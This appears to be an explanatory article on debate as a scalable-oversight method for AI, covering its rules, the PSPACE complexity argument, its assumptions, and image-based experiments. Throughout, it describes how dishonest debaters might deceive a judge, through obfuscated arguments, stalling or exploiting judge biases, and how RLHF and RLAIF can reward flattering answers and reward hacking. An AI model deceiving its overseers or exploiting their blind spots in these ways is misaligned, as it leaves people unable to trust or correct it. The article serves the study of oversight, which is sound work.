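# Debate as a way to check answers beyond the judge's ability: the complexity argument and the experiments

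## The debate game, its judge and the classes of problems it is compared with

Debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems whose answers they cannot check themselves. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, reads the argument and picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and supported it with an analogy from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them.

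Developers steer language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more frequent, so the model also learns from the raters' mistakes. Once a system is more capable than its raters, their feedback may reward answers that only look good, including misleading and flattering ones, according to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Julian Michael, a computer scientist at New York University, asked in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?" Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines as giving AI systems accurate feedback during training despite human judges' limited skill and time.

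An answer can be beyond a judge's ability to check simply because checking it would take too long. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that such a contract does what the client wanted. But if a second system can point to a faulty clause, a person only has to read a few lines and recognise the flaw, which is easier than finding it.

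But the second system may also make mistakes, such as attacking a sound clause, and then its criticism has to be checked too. Irving and colleagues turn this process into a game called debate, in which the players point out flaws in an answer, then flaws in the alleged flaws, and so on until the remaining point is small enough for the person to decide.

### The rules of the game

In its simplest form the game has five rules.

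1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), and each plays to make its own win as likely as possible.

The judge also needs an instruction about what counts as winning. Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

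"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because of the weather. Alice then objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after the opening answers would have overlooked the passport, and one who stopped after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the faster service. The debate therefore continues, even if the judge already feels sure, until one debater resigns because they have nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

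Alice and Bob never list everything that bears on the choice, such as the beaches or the temperature in February. If Alice drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses, since Bali was good enough to beat Alaska. The full case for a destination is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows one branch. That branch is informative because two strong opponents chose it, each looking for the other's weakest point.

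Both debaters in this game are free to give the right answer and compete over who explains it better. Experimenters usually change this rule to test whether a lie can win. They assign the correct answer to one debater, called the honest debater, and a wrong answer to the other, the dishonest debater. Irving and colleagues reason that if the honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a model that learned to play optimally would be honest.

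"AI safety via debate" rests its proposal on what it calls its central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Some of the rules favour the refuter. A liar has to defend its whole story against an equally strong opponent, who can attack any point in it and needs to succeed only once. Still, the paper presents the claim as an empirical matter that could hold for one kind of question and fail for another.

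If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium of the game, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player would gain by changing only its own. They also hope that ordinary training methods can get close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures. If the claim fails, the same reward encourages deception. Irving and colleagues admit that training an AI system to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both debaters whenever both act honestly, but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on, and because two debaters with a shared interest could agree on a consistent lie.

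AI researchers also use "debate" for methods in which several copies of a model discuss a question and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes these methods from debate before a judge. The complexity argument applies only to debate before a judge.

### Training with debates and running them for a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei meant debate as a method of training. A model plays the game against a copy of itself many times, and each verdict serves as the reward used to adjust the model. After training, a user asks a question and the model states its answer, as in the second rule, without an opponent or a judge. The debate can be skipped at this stage if training has taught the model to give answers that would survive an attack. Since human judges are slow and expensive, Irving and colleagues would also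 train another model to predict human verdicts and let it decide most of the games.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way at Google DeepMind. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning with ratings from an AI system instead of people, and reward hacking is when a model learns to exploit errors in its ratings.) The model plays both roles. As the generator it solves a mathematics problem, and as the critic it argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model, which stays fixed during training, judges each exchange eight times. If the generator receives a share *r* of the votes, its reward is *r* and the critic's is 1 − *r*. For example, if six of the eight votes go to the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The two rewards add up to one instead of zero, but this does not change the equilibria.

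People can also use debate to help make a decision. A doctor or an engineer with a question can have two models argue about it, read the arguments and decide. A wrong verdict then means a wrong decision. In training, a single wrong verdict has only a small effect among many thousands, and if the judge's errors are random they should partly cancel. Systematic errors are more harmful in training, because training rewards the model for exploiting them. If a judge favours long arguments, this may mislead an engineer once, but a model in training can gain reward from it repeatedly.

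Most experiments have instructed existing models to debate, without training them for it, and measured how well a judge decides. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They acknowledged that judge accuracy in such experiments is a proxy, because the theory guarantees accurate supervision only for debaters whose training on the judge's verdicts has converged. Even successful training would not be enough to show that a system is safe. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety argument in which a developer would have to show that the system has become good at the game, that being good at it implies being mostly honest, that the honesty will last once the system is in use, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. They do not think anyone can yet make that argument convincingly.

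### P, NP and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues compare kinds of supervision with complexity classes to describe how hard a problem a judge could supervise. Quanta Magazine's *A Short Guide to Hard Problems* defines a complexity class as a group of problems that a computer can solve with less than some fixed amount of a resource such as time or memory. The amount depends on the size of the problem, so the important measure is how fast it grows as problems get larger.

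A method for solving a problem on a map of *n* cities runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. With 60 cities, *n*³ is 216,000 steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a fraction of a millisecond. If the steps instead double with each added city, the method needs 2ⁿ steps, and the same computer would take about 36 years for 60 cities and about 37,000 years for 70. Computer scientists therefore use polynomial time as a rough limit on what is feasible to compute.

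P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. "Is there a route from Lyon to Turin shorter than 350 kilometres?" is in P because a good method can find the shortest route between two cities in roughly *n*² steps (*What's your problem*, in the mathematics magazine Plus).

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which, whenever the answer is yes, there is a solution that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a round trip through all the cities on a map can stay under 5,000 kilometres. Anyone given such a trip can check it by adding up the distances, but finding one can be difficult. *Intractable problems*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Illinois, explains that the shortest route between two cities roughly follows the line that joins them, while the shortest tour of all the cities might use almost any road, so one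 can rule out very little in advance. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP is the larger class, but nobody has proved it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* calls this perhaps the most fundamental conjecture in theoretical computer science.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. One example is deciding whether the player to move can force a win from a position in a long board game, such as Go with a cap on the number of turns. Showing a winning first move isn't enough to prove it, since the opponent has many replies, each of which needs an answer, which has its own replies. A written-out winning strategy would cover all of them and could be too large for anyone to check. But a computer can settle the question with little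 memory. It plays one line to the end, notes who won, erases that line and tries the next, so it never stores much more than the line it is examining. This takes an astronomical amount of time, but it needs little memory because memory, unlike time, can be reused, a point made in some University of Washington lecture slides. PSPACE also contains all of NP, because a computer can try every candidate solution in turn in the same small space. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, though it would be a great surprise if it were not.

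Each complexity class corresponds to a way of supervising a model. P corresponds to tasks a person can do, which the model learns by imitating demonstrations. NP corresponds to tasks where a person can recognize a good result, even if they can't produce one. For example, someone who can't make a simulated robot do a backflip can still rate its attempts, and the model can be trained on those ratings. If *q* is the question and *H* the judge's test, the model looks for a solution *x* that passes *H*(*q*, *x*). Debate adds an opponent, which makes the condition stricter. There must be a statement *x* by Alice such that, for every reply *y* by Bob, the judge still finds for Alice. Further turns add more layers of "there is" and "for every", as in the question of whether a player can force a win in Go. With perfect play on both sides and a number of turns polynomial in the question's size, a polynomial-time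 judge can settle any problem in PSPACE.

A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go program, is the best one. But the novice can let a second copy of AlphaZero reply, have the two copies play to the end, and count the score. The result is good evidence about that first move only if both sides played very well, because a game between poor players depends mostly on their blunders. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy, and do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

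### What experimenters measure, and against what

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's verdict is correct. Accuracy alone doesn't show how much the debate helped, because most experiments offer two answers, so guessing would be right half the time, and judges often know something about the subject already. The natural baseline is the accuracy of the same judge answering alone.

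The usual second comparison is consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. It goes back to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study by Michael and colleagues with human debaters. In many versions the judge may question the adviser, but the adviser never sees an opponent's arguments, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) points out. Experimenters commonly assign the adviser the wrong answer in half of the cases, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%. Kenton and colleagues chose this split in 2024 to imitate a worst case of RLHF, in which raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and they concede that it makes consultancy easy to beat.

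In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, a judge who always believes it is also right 90% of the time. The judge can therefore be highly accurate without noticing any of the adviser's errors. Elasky and colleagues still prefer open consultancy as the cleaner comparison with debate, because the adviser has no opponent but does not have to argue for an answer it would reject.

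An experiment also needs debaters who have some advantage over the judge, and questions whose answers the experimenters know. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters more knowledge as a substitute for superior intelligence. In this setup, called an information gap, the debaters see a picture or a text that the judge can't see, and can reveal only small pieces of it. In an ability gap, the judge sees the same material as the debaters but reasons less well, usually because the judge is a smaller or older model.

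*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists drawbacks of both methods. Hiding a text from the judge limits only what the judge knows, whereas a future AI system will probably also reason and persuade better than the people who supervise it. Using a weaker model as judge comes closer to that situation, but the model may be too weak to follow the arguments, and the gap between it and the debaters may not resemble the gap between people and superhuman systems. Gaps in knowledge and ability can also occur together. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave their debaters no privileged text and relied on the difference between a strong model and its judges. However, their questions concerned scientific developments that few members of the public have heard of, so the debaters very likely also knew more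 than the human judges. Irving told Quanta Magazine that debaters have to be better than the judge, and that what "better" means depends on the task. He gave the examples of a reading test, where it means knowledge, and wiring a house, where it may mean something else.

The PSPACE result is a theorem, so it needs no experimental support. Experiments can test whether real debaters and judges satisfy its assumptions, and a rise in judge accuracy with debate is evidence for the theory only to the extent that the experiment could have shown those assumptions to be false. If the judge could not see the text, accuracy may have risen simply because the two debaters quoted the decisive passage, which would help even if lies were easy to defend. If nobody trained the debaters, they probably fell far short of the optimal play that the theorem assumes, so a rise in accuracy would not necessarily confirm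 the theory, nor would a failure to help the judge refute it.

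## What the complexity argument proves and what it assumes

The PSPACE theorem concerns a simplified debate in which a computer program replaces the human judge. The program, *H*, runs in polynomial time and without error. It reads the question and the debate, then answers yes or no. The debaters have unlimited computing power. These simplifications let Irving and colleagues ask how the range of questions *H* can settle grows with the number of statements in the debate.

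### From one statement to a full debate

Without any statements, *H* can settle only problems in P, and with one statement from Alice it can settle problems in NP.

One statement from Alice is not always enough for *H* to check an answer. Suppose an engineer asks whether some circuit with at most 100 gates could replace a larger one on a chip without changing any output. Alice can present a candidate, but if it has 60 inputs, *H* cannot try all 2⁶⁰ (about a billion billion) settings. If the candidate is faulty, Bob can name one setting for which the two circuits give different outputs, and *H* only has to run both circuits once. The answer is yes if there is a circuit *x* with at most 100 gates such that, for every setting *y* that Bob might name, the outputs agree. Problems of this form make up the class Σ₂P.

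A third statement adds another "there is", and a fourth adds another "for every". The order of these steps matters. Suppose Alice and Bob each set a switch to on or off, and Alice wins if the switches differ. If Bob moves first, Alice can always win, because for every setting he picks, there is an opposite one she can pick. If Alice moves first, she loses, because Bob can copy her.

| Statements before the verdict | The answer is yes if | Class |
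|---|---|---|
| 0 | *H*(*q*) | P |
| 1 | there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| 2 | there is an *x* such that for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P |
| a fixed number *n* | the same, with *n* alternating steps | ΣₙP |
| a number that grows polynomially with the size of the question | the same, with as many alternating steps as statements | PSPACE |

The classes with a fixed number of statements together form the polynomial hierarchy. Each class contains the ones below it, and most computer scientists believe that each is larger than the one below, but nobody has proved it. In each class, the same number of statements has to be enough for questions of every size. It would not be enough for board games, for example, because games on larger boards take more moves. If the number of statements can grow with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE.

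### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 of Irving and colleagues states that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. Their proof takes two sentences because it relies on the textbook result that every problem in PSPACE has a form like the last row of the table. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea that all-powerful debaters could convince a limited judge back to work on alternating Turing machines from 1981.

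The textbook argument is easier to follow as a debate. Suppose a computer with 300 bits of memory can answer the question. Its memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states. A computation that returned to an earlier state would repeat forever, so one that ends takes fewer than 2³⁰⁰ steps. That limit is about 10⁹⁰, far more than anyone could check one by one.

Alice claims that the computation ends in "yes". To support this, she writes down what the memory contains halfway through. She is now claiming that the computer gets from the start to this midpoint and that it gets from the midpoint to "yes". Bob disputes one of these two claims. Alice then writes down the memory halfway through the disputed part, Bob again chooses a half, and so on. After 300 halvings they disagree about a single step, and *H* checks whether the program turns the memory state before it into the one after it.

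If the correct answer is yes, Alice can give the true contents of the memory at each midpoint. Both halves of her claim are then true, so Bob can never lead her to a false step. If the correct answer is no, Alice's claim is false, and at least one half must be false whatever midpoint she writes down, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. Bob chooses a false half each time, so the last step is also false. Alice can therefore force a win exactly when the answer is yes.

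Each statement is about as long as the memory, the number of halvings is the number of bits in that memory, and *H* examines one step. All of these grow polynomially, which completes the proof. Conversely, a computer with polynomial memory can play through all the possible debates one after another, as in the example of Go, so debates of this kind settle exactly the problems in PSPACE.

The theorem lets its user choose the judge program *H* to suit the problem. A human judge is not a program written for the question at hand, so the theorem does not show that a person would judge in the way the proof requires.

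### Counting the primes up to 100

Irving and colleagues use the same halving method for counting prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims there are 26. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half where he thinks her count is wrong.

| Alice's counts | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 up to 50, and 11 from 51 to 100 | 15 and 10 | 51 to 100 |
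| 6 from 51 to 75, and 5 from 76 to 100 | 6 and 4 | 76 to 100 |
| 2 from 76 to 88, and 3 from 89 to 100 | 2 and 2 | 89 to 100 |
| 2 from 89 to 94, and 1 from 95 to 100 | 1 and 1 | 89 to 94 |
| 2 from 89 to 91, and 0 from 92 to 94 | 1 and 0 | 89 to 91 |
| 1 from 89 to 90, and 1 for the number 91 | 1 and 0 | 91 |

In each row, the judge checks that Alice's two counts add up to the number she gave for the whole range. At the end, the judge tests whether 91 is prime, finds that it is 7 × 13, and decides for Bob. The judge does six additions and one primality test, instead of the hundred tests needed to count the primes directly.

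Alice could have put her extra prime somewhere else, for instance by claiming 16 primes up to 50. But she had to put it somewhere, because the correct counts for the two halves add up to 25. If she had claimed 25 at the start, she could have given the true count for every range, and Bob could not have won.

Doubling the range adds only one halving. A debate about how many primes there are up to a million takes about 20 halvings, and one about the primes up to 2²⁰⁰ takes 200. The fastest known method of counting them directly takes a number of steps close to the square root of the range. For 2²⁰⁰ that is about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

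Debate reduces the judge's work but not the debaters'. Bob needs to know that there are 10 primes from 51 to 100 and 4 from 76 to 100. Alice's false counts add up correctly, so without the true counts he cannot tell which half is wrong. If he guessed, he would have to guess right six times in a row, a chance of 1 in 64. After one wrong guess, Alice could tell the truth for the rest of the debate and win. With 20 halvings, his chance falls to about one in a million. An honest Alice needs the true counts too. The theorem assumes that both debaters can compute without limit, so both can find these counts.

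### The five conditions

Five conditions must hold for debate to extend a real judge's reach as the theorem describes. Later sections refer to them by number.

1. The question exceeds the judge's ability even with all the material in view.
2. The question splits into steps.
3. The judge decides the final step correctly.
4. There are enough rounds to reach the final step.
5. The debaters play almost optimally, at a cost they can afford.

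The theorem would still be true without condition 1, but there would be no need for a debate. In the prime example, the judge knows what a prime is and can look at any number from 1 to 100, but doesn't have time to test them all. A judge who fails only because someone has hidden a text could answer by reading it. Irving and colleagues extend debate to material that is too large to show, such as a picture of the sky with ten billion pixels, by letting the debaters reveal small parts of it. This works only if the debaters can't lie about what they reveal. Debating whether a coin landed on heads is not useful if nobody ever shows the coin.

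Condition 2 always holds for a computation, since one can stop it halfway and inspect its memory. Arguments in ordinary language may not divide so neatly. Many judgments depend on weighing several kinds of evidence, but a debate follows only one. One debater can summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary, but Irving and colleagues are confident of this procedure only when the pieces combine by something as simple as addition. Random processes cause another problem. If Alice claims that a fair coin landed on heads a hundred times in a row, Bob can make her narrow this down to a single toss, but one toss landing on heads is not suspicious. She could likewise choose the random events in a simulation so that each step is plausible but the result is extremely improbable. Fixing the random numbers in advance restores the theorem, though Irving and colleagues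 doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game.

Condition 3 requires more of people than it does of *H*. People tend to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. The final step may also contain words the judge does not know. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof of several thousand pages that ends with a short inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints", terms from an abstract branch of mathematics. Someone who has never heard of them may still see that the conclusion follows from premises both debaters accept. But a debater might also slip in a flawed inference that looks valid, and only experiments can show how often people would miss it.

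A judge's errors can also lead to a disproportionate number of wrong answers in training. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, modelled debaters who do not know the judge's test in advance. The debaters answer a series of questions and learn the judge's verdict on each debate, but never see the correct answers. In one example, cooperating debaters with an error-free judge can keep the expected number of wrong answers below nine, however long the series lasts. If the judge is expected to err *k* times, the debaters can be forced into at least 1.5*k* wrong answers on average. In other examples each error does more damage, and the number of wrong answers grows in proportion to *k* times the number that would be unavoidable with an error-free judge. By contrast, in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, the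 learner's error rate can approach the share of wrong labels. Lechner and colleagues built their examples to be difficult, so the results show that a small share of wrong verdicts can ruin training, but not how often this would happen.

One can partly measure whether a debate has had enough rounds, as condition 4 demands. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for an opinion after every statement. If each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end, the debate was too short. They would also let a debater argue that a question would take too long to settle. In a game of Go with a limit of 100 moves, Alice can claim that nobody can force a win that soon, and then try to hold out. Bob refutes her if he wins within 100 moves; otherwise, the judge should reward her for admitting ignorance. The judge must not accept such a claim without giving the other debater a chance to refute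 it, because debaters could then plead ignorance about everything.

Theorem 1 meets condition 5 by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computation. When their computation is limited, a dishonest debater may be able to produce an argument whose flaw the honest one cannot find. This is called the obfuscated-arguments problem. A later protocol, doubly-efficient debate, limits the computation the debaters need, but it works for a smaller class of problems. Real debaters will also fall short of optimal play. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters who play nearly optimally will still try to be honest and will merely miss some arguments, but they say this is "far from a solid argument".

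Lechner and colleagues add that a winning strategy can exist without any training process finding it. They doubt that any computer, however advanced, will solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as everything in NP), let alone the hardest problems in PSPACE. When a system seems to do so, as DeepMind's AlphaFold does in predicting protein shapes, it has probably learned regularities in the cases that nature produces. If so, a future system's advantage over people would come mostly from what it has learned, and a theory of debate would have to explain how debaters learn. Competition may even hinder that learning. Lechner and colleagues built a problem in which two opponents, each trying to avoid losing rounds that it could have won, can give wrong answers half the time, while two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

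Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and conclude no more than that, in principle, debate could be limited only by the power of the models and the skill of the people who train them, rather than by the judge's ability. They also list more realistic theoretical models as future work.

### Debates that end too early

What the debaters are allowed to say affects how badly a debate can go if it is slightly too short. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) analysed a simple kind of debate in which every argument reveals one fact. In their model, the world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question asks for a quantity that depends on them. Both debaters know all the values. They take turns revealing one feature at a time and cannot lie about it. After *N* rounds, each debater has revealed *N*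 features, and the judge works out the expected answer from the revealed values and correct background probabilities. A debater's score depends on how much closer its answer is to the judge's estimate than the opponent's answer is.

In a debate with *N* rounds, if the answer depends on at most *N* features, either debater can reveal all of them alone, so the judge reaches the right answer. With one more relevant feature, the judge's error can be as large as the scale allows. Suppose the question is whether six features all have the value 1. They do, but the judge initially considers it practically impossible that any of them does. In five rounds, the honest debater can reveal only five of them, while the liar reveals irrelevant features. The judge still expects the sixth to be below 1 and answers no.

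Debate fails differently when the question is whether an odd or even number of features have the value 1. If each feature is as likely to be 0 as 1, the judge has no idea of the answer until every relevant feature is known. A debater who reveals no relevant features can keep the judge's estimate at one half, and then the best strategy for both debaters is to answer "one half", which is never right. If the judge expects most features to be 0, the estimate switches between confidently odd and confidently even each time a debater reveals a 1.

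A dishonest debater can also stall. In the holiday example, Alice's objection about the passport forced Bob to use a statement on the faster service. Kovařík and Carey construct questions with many such objections, each improbable beforehand and each with an equally improbable answer. Some objections take several rounds to answer, so the honest debater may run out of rounds before reaching the main point.

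Short debates do better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence. Each argument then adds to or subtracts from the judge's log-odds, which is the logarithm of the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose the odds start even, and the evidence in favour has strengths 3, 2 and 1 while the evidence against has strengths 2 and 1. After two rounds, each debater has used their two strongest arguments, and the judge ends at 5 − 3 = 2, a probability of 88%. All the evidence together would give 6 − 3 = 3, or 95%. The error is the difference in total strength between the two sides' unused arguments, so it is zero when they are equally strong. Because the debaters use their strongest arguments first, the judge can also bound how much the remaining rounds could change the result, and stop once the losing side can no longer catch up.

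Another favourable case is a question in which some features matter much more than others. Here each argument reveals only one binary digit of a feature. Kovařík and Carey show that if each feature matters half as much as the one before, and the answers lie within a range of width 1, the error after *N* rounds is at most 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>, where *k* is √*N* rounded down. After 16 rounds this is 1/16, and after 100 rounds it is about a thousandth, even if the answer depends on infinitely many features.

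They also propose checking whether swapping the order of speaking makes much difference to who wins. If it does, the debate is probably not a reliable guide to the truth, because in their model the debater who speaks last has an advantage, and the error is at least half as large as the range of answers that optimal debaters might give.

These results are less favorable to debate than Theorem 1 because the debaters can only reveal features. Counting the primes up to 100 by revealing features could require a fact about each of the hundred numbers. The halving debate reached a single number in six rounds because Alice made claims about whole ranges and was held to them. The same method would settle whether the count is odd or even, with Alice answering that question for each half. Kovařík and Carey left such high-level claims out of their model but consider them critical to the success of debate.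 Their results therefore apply most directly to debates in which the debaters do little more than show the judge evidence.

### How much of a debate the judge must read

A debate with enough rounds may still contain more statements than a person has time to read, even if their number is polynomial. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) introduced a measure called Debate Query Complexity, which is the smallest number of bits that a judge has to inspect, in the input and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict whatever the dishonest debater does.

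The judge needs to read only a small number of bits. The debaters first hold their debate. Alice then writes out every step of the calculation by which *H* would reach its verdict, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, a technique known as cross-examination. The judge reads which step Bob chose and checks only that one. If the calculation has *m* elementary operations, identifying the step takes log₂ *m* bits. The judge then reads three more bits, the result of the operation and the two values that went into it. For a calculation with a million operations, the judge reads about 23 bits in total.

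Because *H* runs in polynomial time, *m* is at most some power of the input's length *n*, so log₂ *m* is at most a fixed multiple of log₂ *n*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to derive their main result, that the problems a judge can decide by inspecting on the order of log *n* bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE except that the computer also gets a hint of polynomial length, which may depend on the input's size but not on its content. The judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must inspect at least log₂ *n* bits, or at least log₂ *n* − 3 if the judge picks bits at random and accepts being wrong a third of the time.

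Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that for an input of a million bits, the judge needs to read only around 20 bits, however hard the problem is. That figure is log₂ of a million, which is the minimum. Their own formula gives about 43 bits for a judge whose calculation takes *n*² operations, where *n* is the input length, though that is still very few compared with a million.

The measure counts only what the judge reads, not what the debaters have to write and compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power, as the 2018 theorem does. They leave open what happens if that power is limited, if the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters cannot inspect, or if the verdict depends on a person's values. They also have not tested whether debates between real models need so little reading. A person who judges an argument in words reads sentences instead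 of single bits, and may need a lot of context to understand one sentence. Bob can find a faulty step in Alice's version of the judge's calculation by redoing it, but this does not help him with the debate that came before. To win the argument about primes, he would still have to know how many there are in every disputed range.

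## Image games in which the judge sees only a few pixels

In 2018, AI systems could beat people at Go but were weaker than people at most other tasks, and language models were not good enough to hold a debate. Irving and colleagues therefore tested debate using debaters who knew more than the judge, as a substitute for debaters who reasoned better. The judge sees only the few pixels that the debaters reveal from a picture. The picture stands for a body of information too large for a person to take in, and they compare each pixel to one point in a spoken argument. Later experimenters created the same gap in knowledge with written passages.

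### Debating a handwritten digit

The first game used MNIST, a standard set of small images of white handwritten digits on black. Irving and colleagues trained two small neural networks beforehand as judges, one to recognise a digit from six random non-black pixels and the other from four. The six-pixel judge was right 59.4% of the time and the four-pixel judge 48.2%, compared with 10% for guessing.

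Both debaters see the image. The honest debater states the true digit and the dishonest one states a wrong digit. They then take turns revealing one non-black pixel each, until the judge has four or six. They cannot lie about a pixel, but they choose which ones to show. The judge, a neural network, gives each of the ten digits a score, and the debater whose digit has the higher score wins, regardless of the other eight scores.

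In an example from Irving and colleagues, the image shows a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which a 6 would also have. The honest debater reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s are empty, and the judge picks 5.

The debaters are untrained and choose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which stands in for optimal play. Before each move, a program tries 10,000 possible continuations, scores the results with the judge network, and spends most of its effort on the moves that turn out well. The program can query the actual judge as often as needed, so it can find the judge's weaknesses directly. In this respect, the game comes closer to condition 5, nearly optimal play, than a debate between untrained language models does.

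The judge stays fixed while the debaters play. Irving and colleagues chose not to train it together with the debaters because that would require the correct answers, which debate is meant to do without.

| Pixels revealed | Judge on random pixels | Debate, liar names a digit first | Debate, liar names no digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The debate columns give the share of test images on which the honest debater won, averaged over which debater went first. The program played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits, and the liar won the image if any of the nine lies succeeded, so the honest debater gained no advantage from the judge choosing between two digits instead of ten. Because the liar had nine chances to benefit from a poor search, Irving and colleagues averaged three runs for each lie. Without this averaging, the results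 were a little over one percentage point lower.

"AI safety via debate" attributes the improvement over random pixels to the digits themselves: an image of a 5 probably has more pixels that look convincingly like part of a 5 than like part of any other digit. Six pixels, three chosen by an honest debater and three by a liar, therefore give the judge more information than six random ones.

### Why the liar has to name its digit

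In the last column of the table, the liar does not commit to a digit and wins if the judge gives any wrong digit the highest score. This rule removes about half of the improvement over random pixels when the judge sees six pixels, and more than two thirds when the judge sees four.

Suppose again that the image shows a 5. If the liar has said "6", the honest debater only needs to show pixels that a 6 would not have, even if they would fit a 9. A liar who has not committed to a digit can wait for those pixels and then try to make the image look like a 9. So if the liar has to commit, it is enough that for every lie there is a way of playing that beats it, but otherwise there has to be one way of playing that beats all nine lies. The order of "for every" and "there is" matters here, as it did in the game with two switches. Irving and colleagues see this as a reason why short debates can work,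 since a claim stated at the start leaves fewer arguments to cover.

The order of play also matters more when the liar has not committed to a particular answer. With four pixels and an uncommitted liar, the honest debater won 68.4% of the time going second and 51.0% going first. When the liar had committed, the figures were 86.7% and 83.8%. Kovařík and Carey modelled their feature debates on this game, and their check for order effects would have correctly identified the uncommitted version as less reliable. The judge in their model has the same weakness as the judge in this game, since both treat what the debaters reveal as if nobody had selected it to persuade.

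Even with commitment, some lies worked, mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The rules allowed debaters to show only non-black pixels, so the honest debater could not refute an 8 by showing a black spot where an 8 has a stroke. Irving and colleagues think this restriction probably explains the pattern.

The game satisfies few of the theory's other conditions. The judge needs help only because most of the image is hidden, so condition 1 fails. The debaters don't split claims into subclaims, as Alice had to in the debate about primes. A debater who reveals a pixel isn't committed to anything about the rest of the image. Nothing forces the liar towards a small false statement, and the judge has to weigh all the revealed pixels at once.

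### Cat or dog

A second game, played between people, does include claims that lead to other claims. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. One debater argues for the right animal and the other for the wrong one. They can say anything, true or false, and draw rectangles on a blank background to show the judge where things are. Each can also reveal one pixel of the photograph during the game, and this pixel is always genuine.

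Irving and colleagues describe a game in which Alice honestly says an image shows a cat and Bob falsely says it shows a dog. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob cannot admit that it is an eye, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice replies that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now has to describe those areas too, and each answer adds another claim that he must keep consistent with the others. Eventually they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and Alice reveals it to the judge.

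Even when each debater can reveal only one pixel, the two can describe much of the picture in words and save their pixels for later. If Alice gives a false colour for a pixel, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so if he doesn't, he has in effect accepted her statement. Kovařík and Carey use a similar example to explain how such debates end: a debater contradicts its own answer, contradicts something it said earlier, or makes a claim specific enough for the judge to check.

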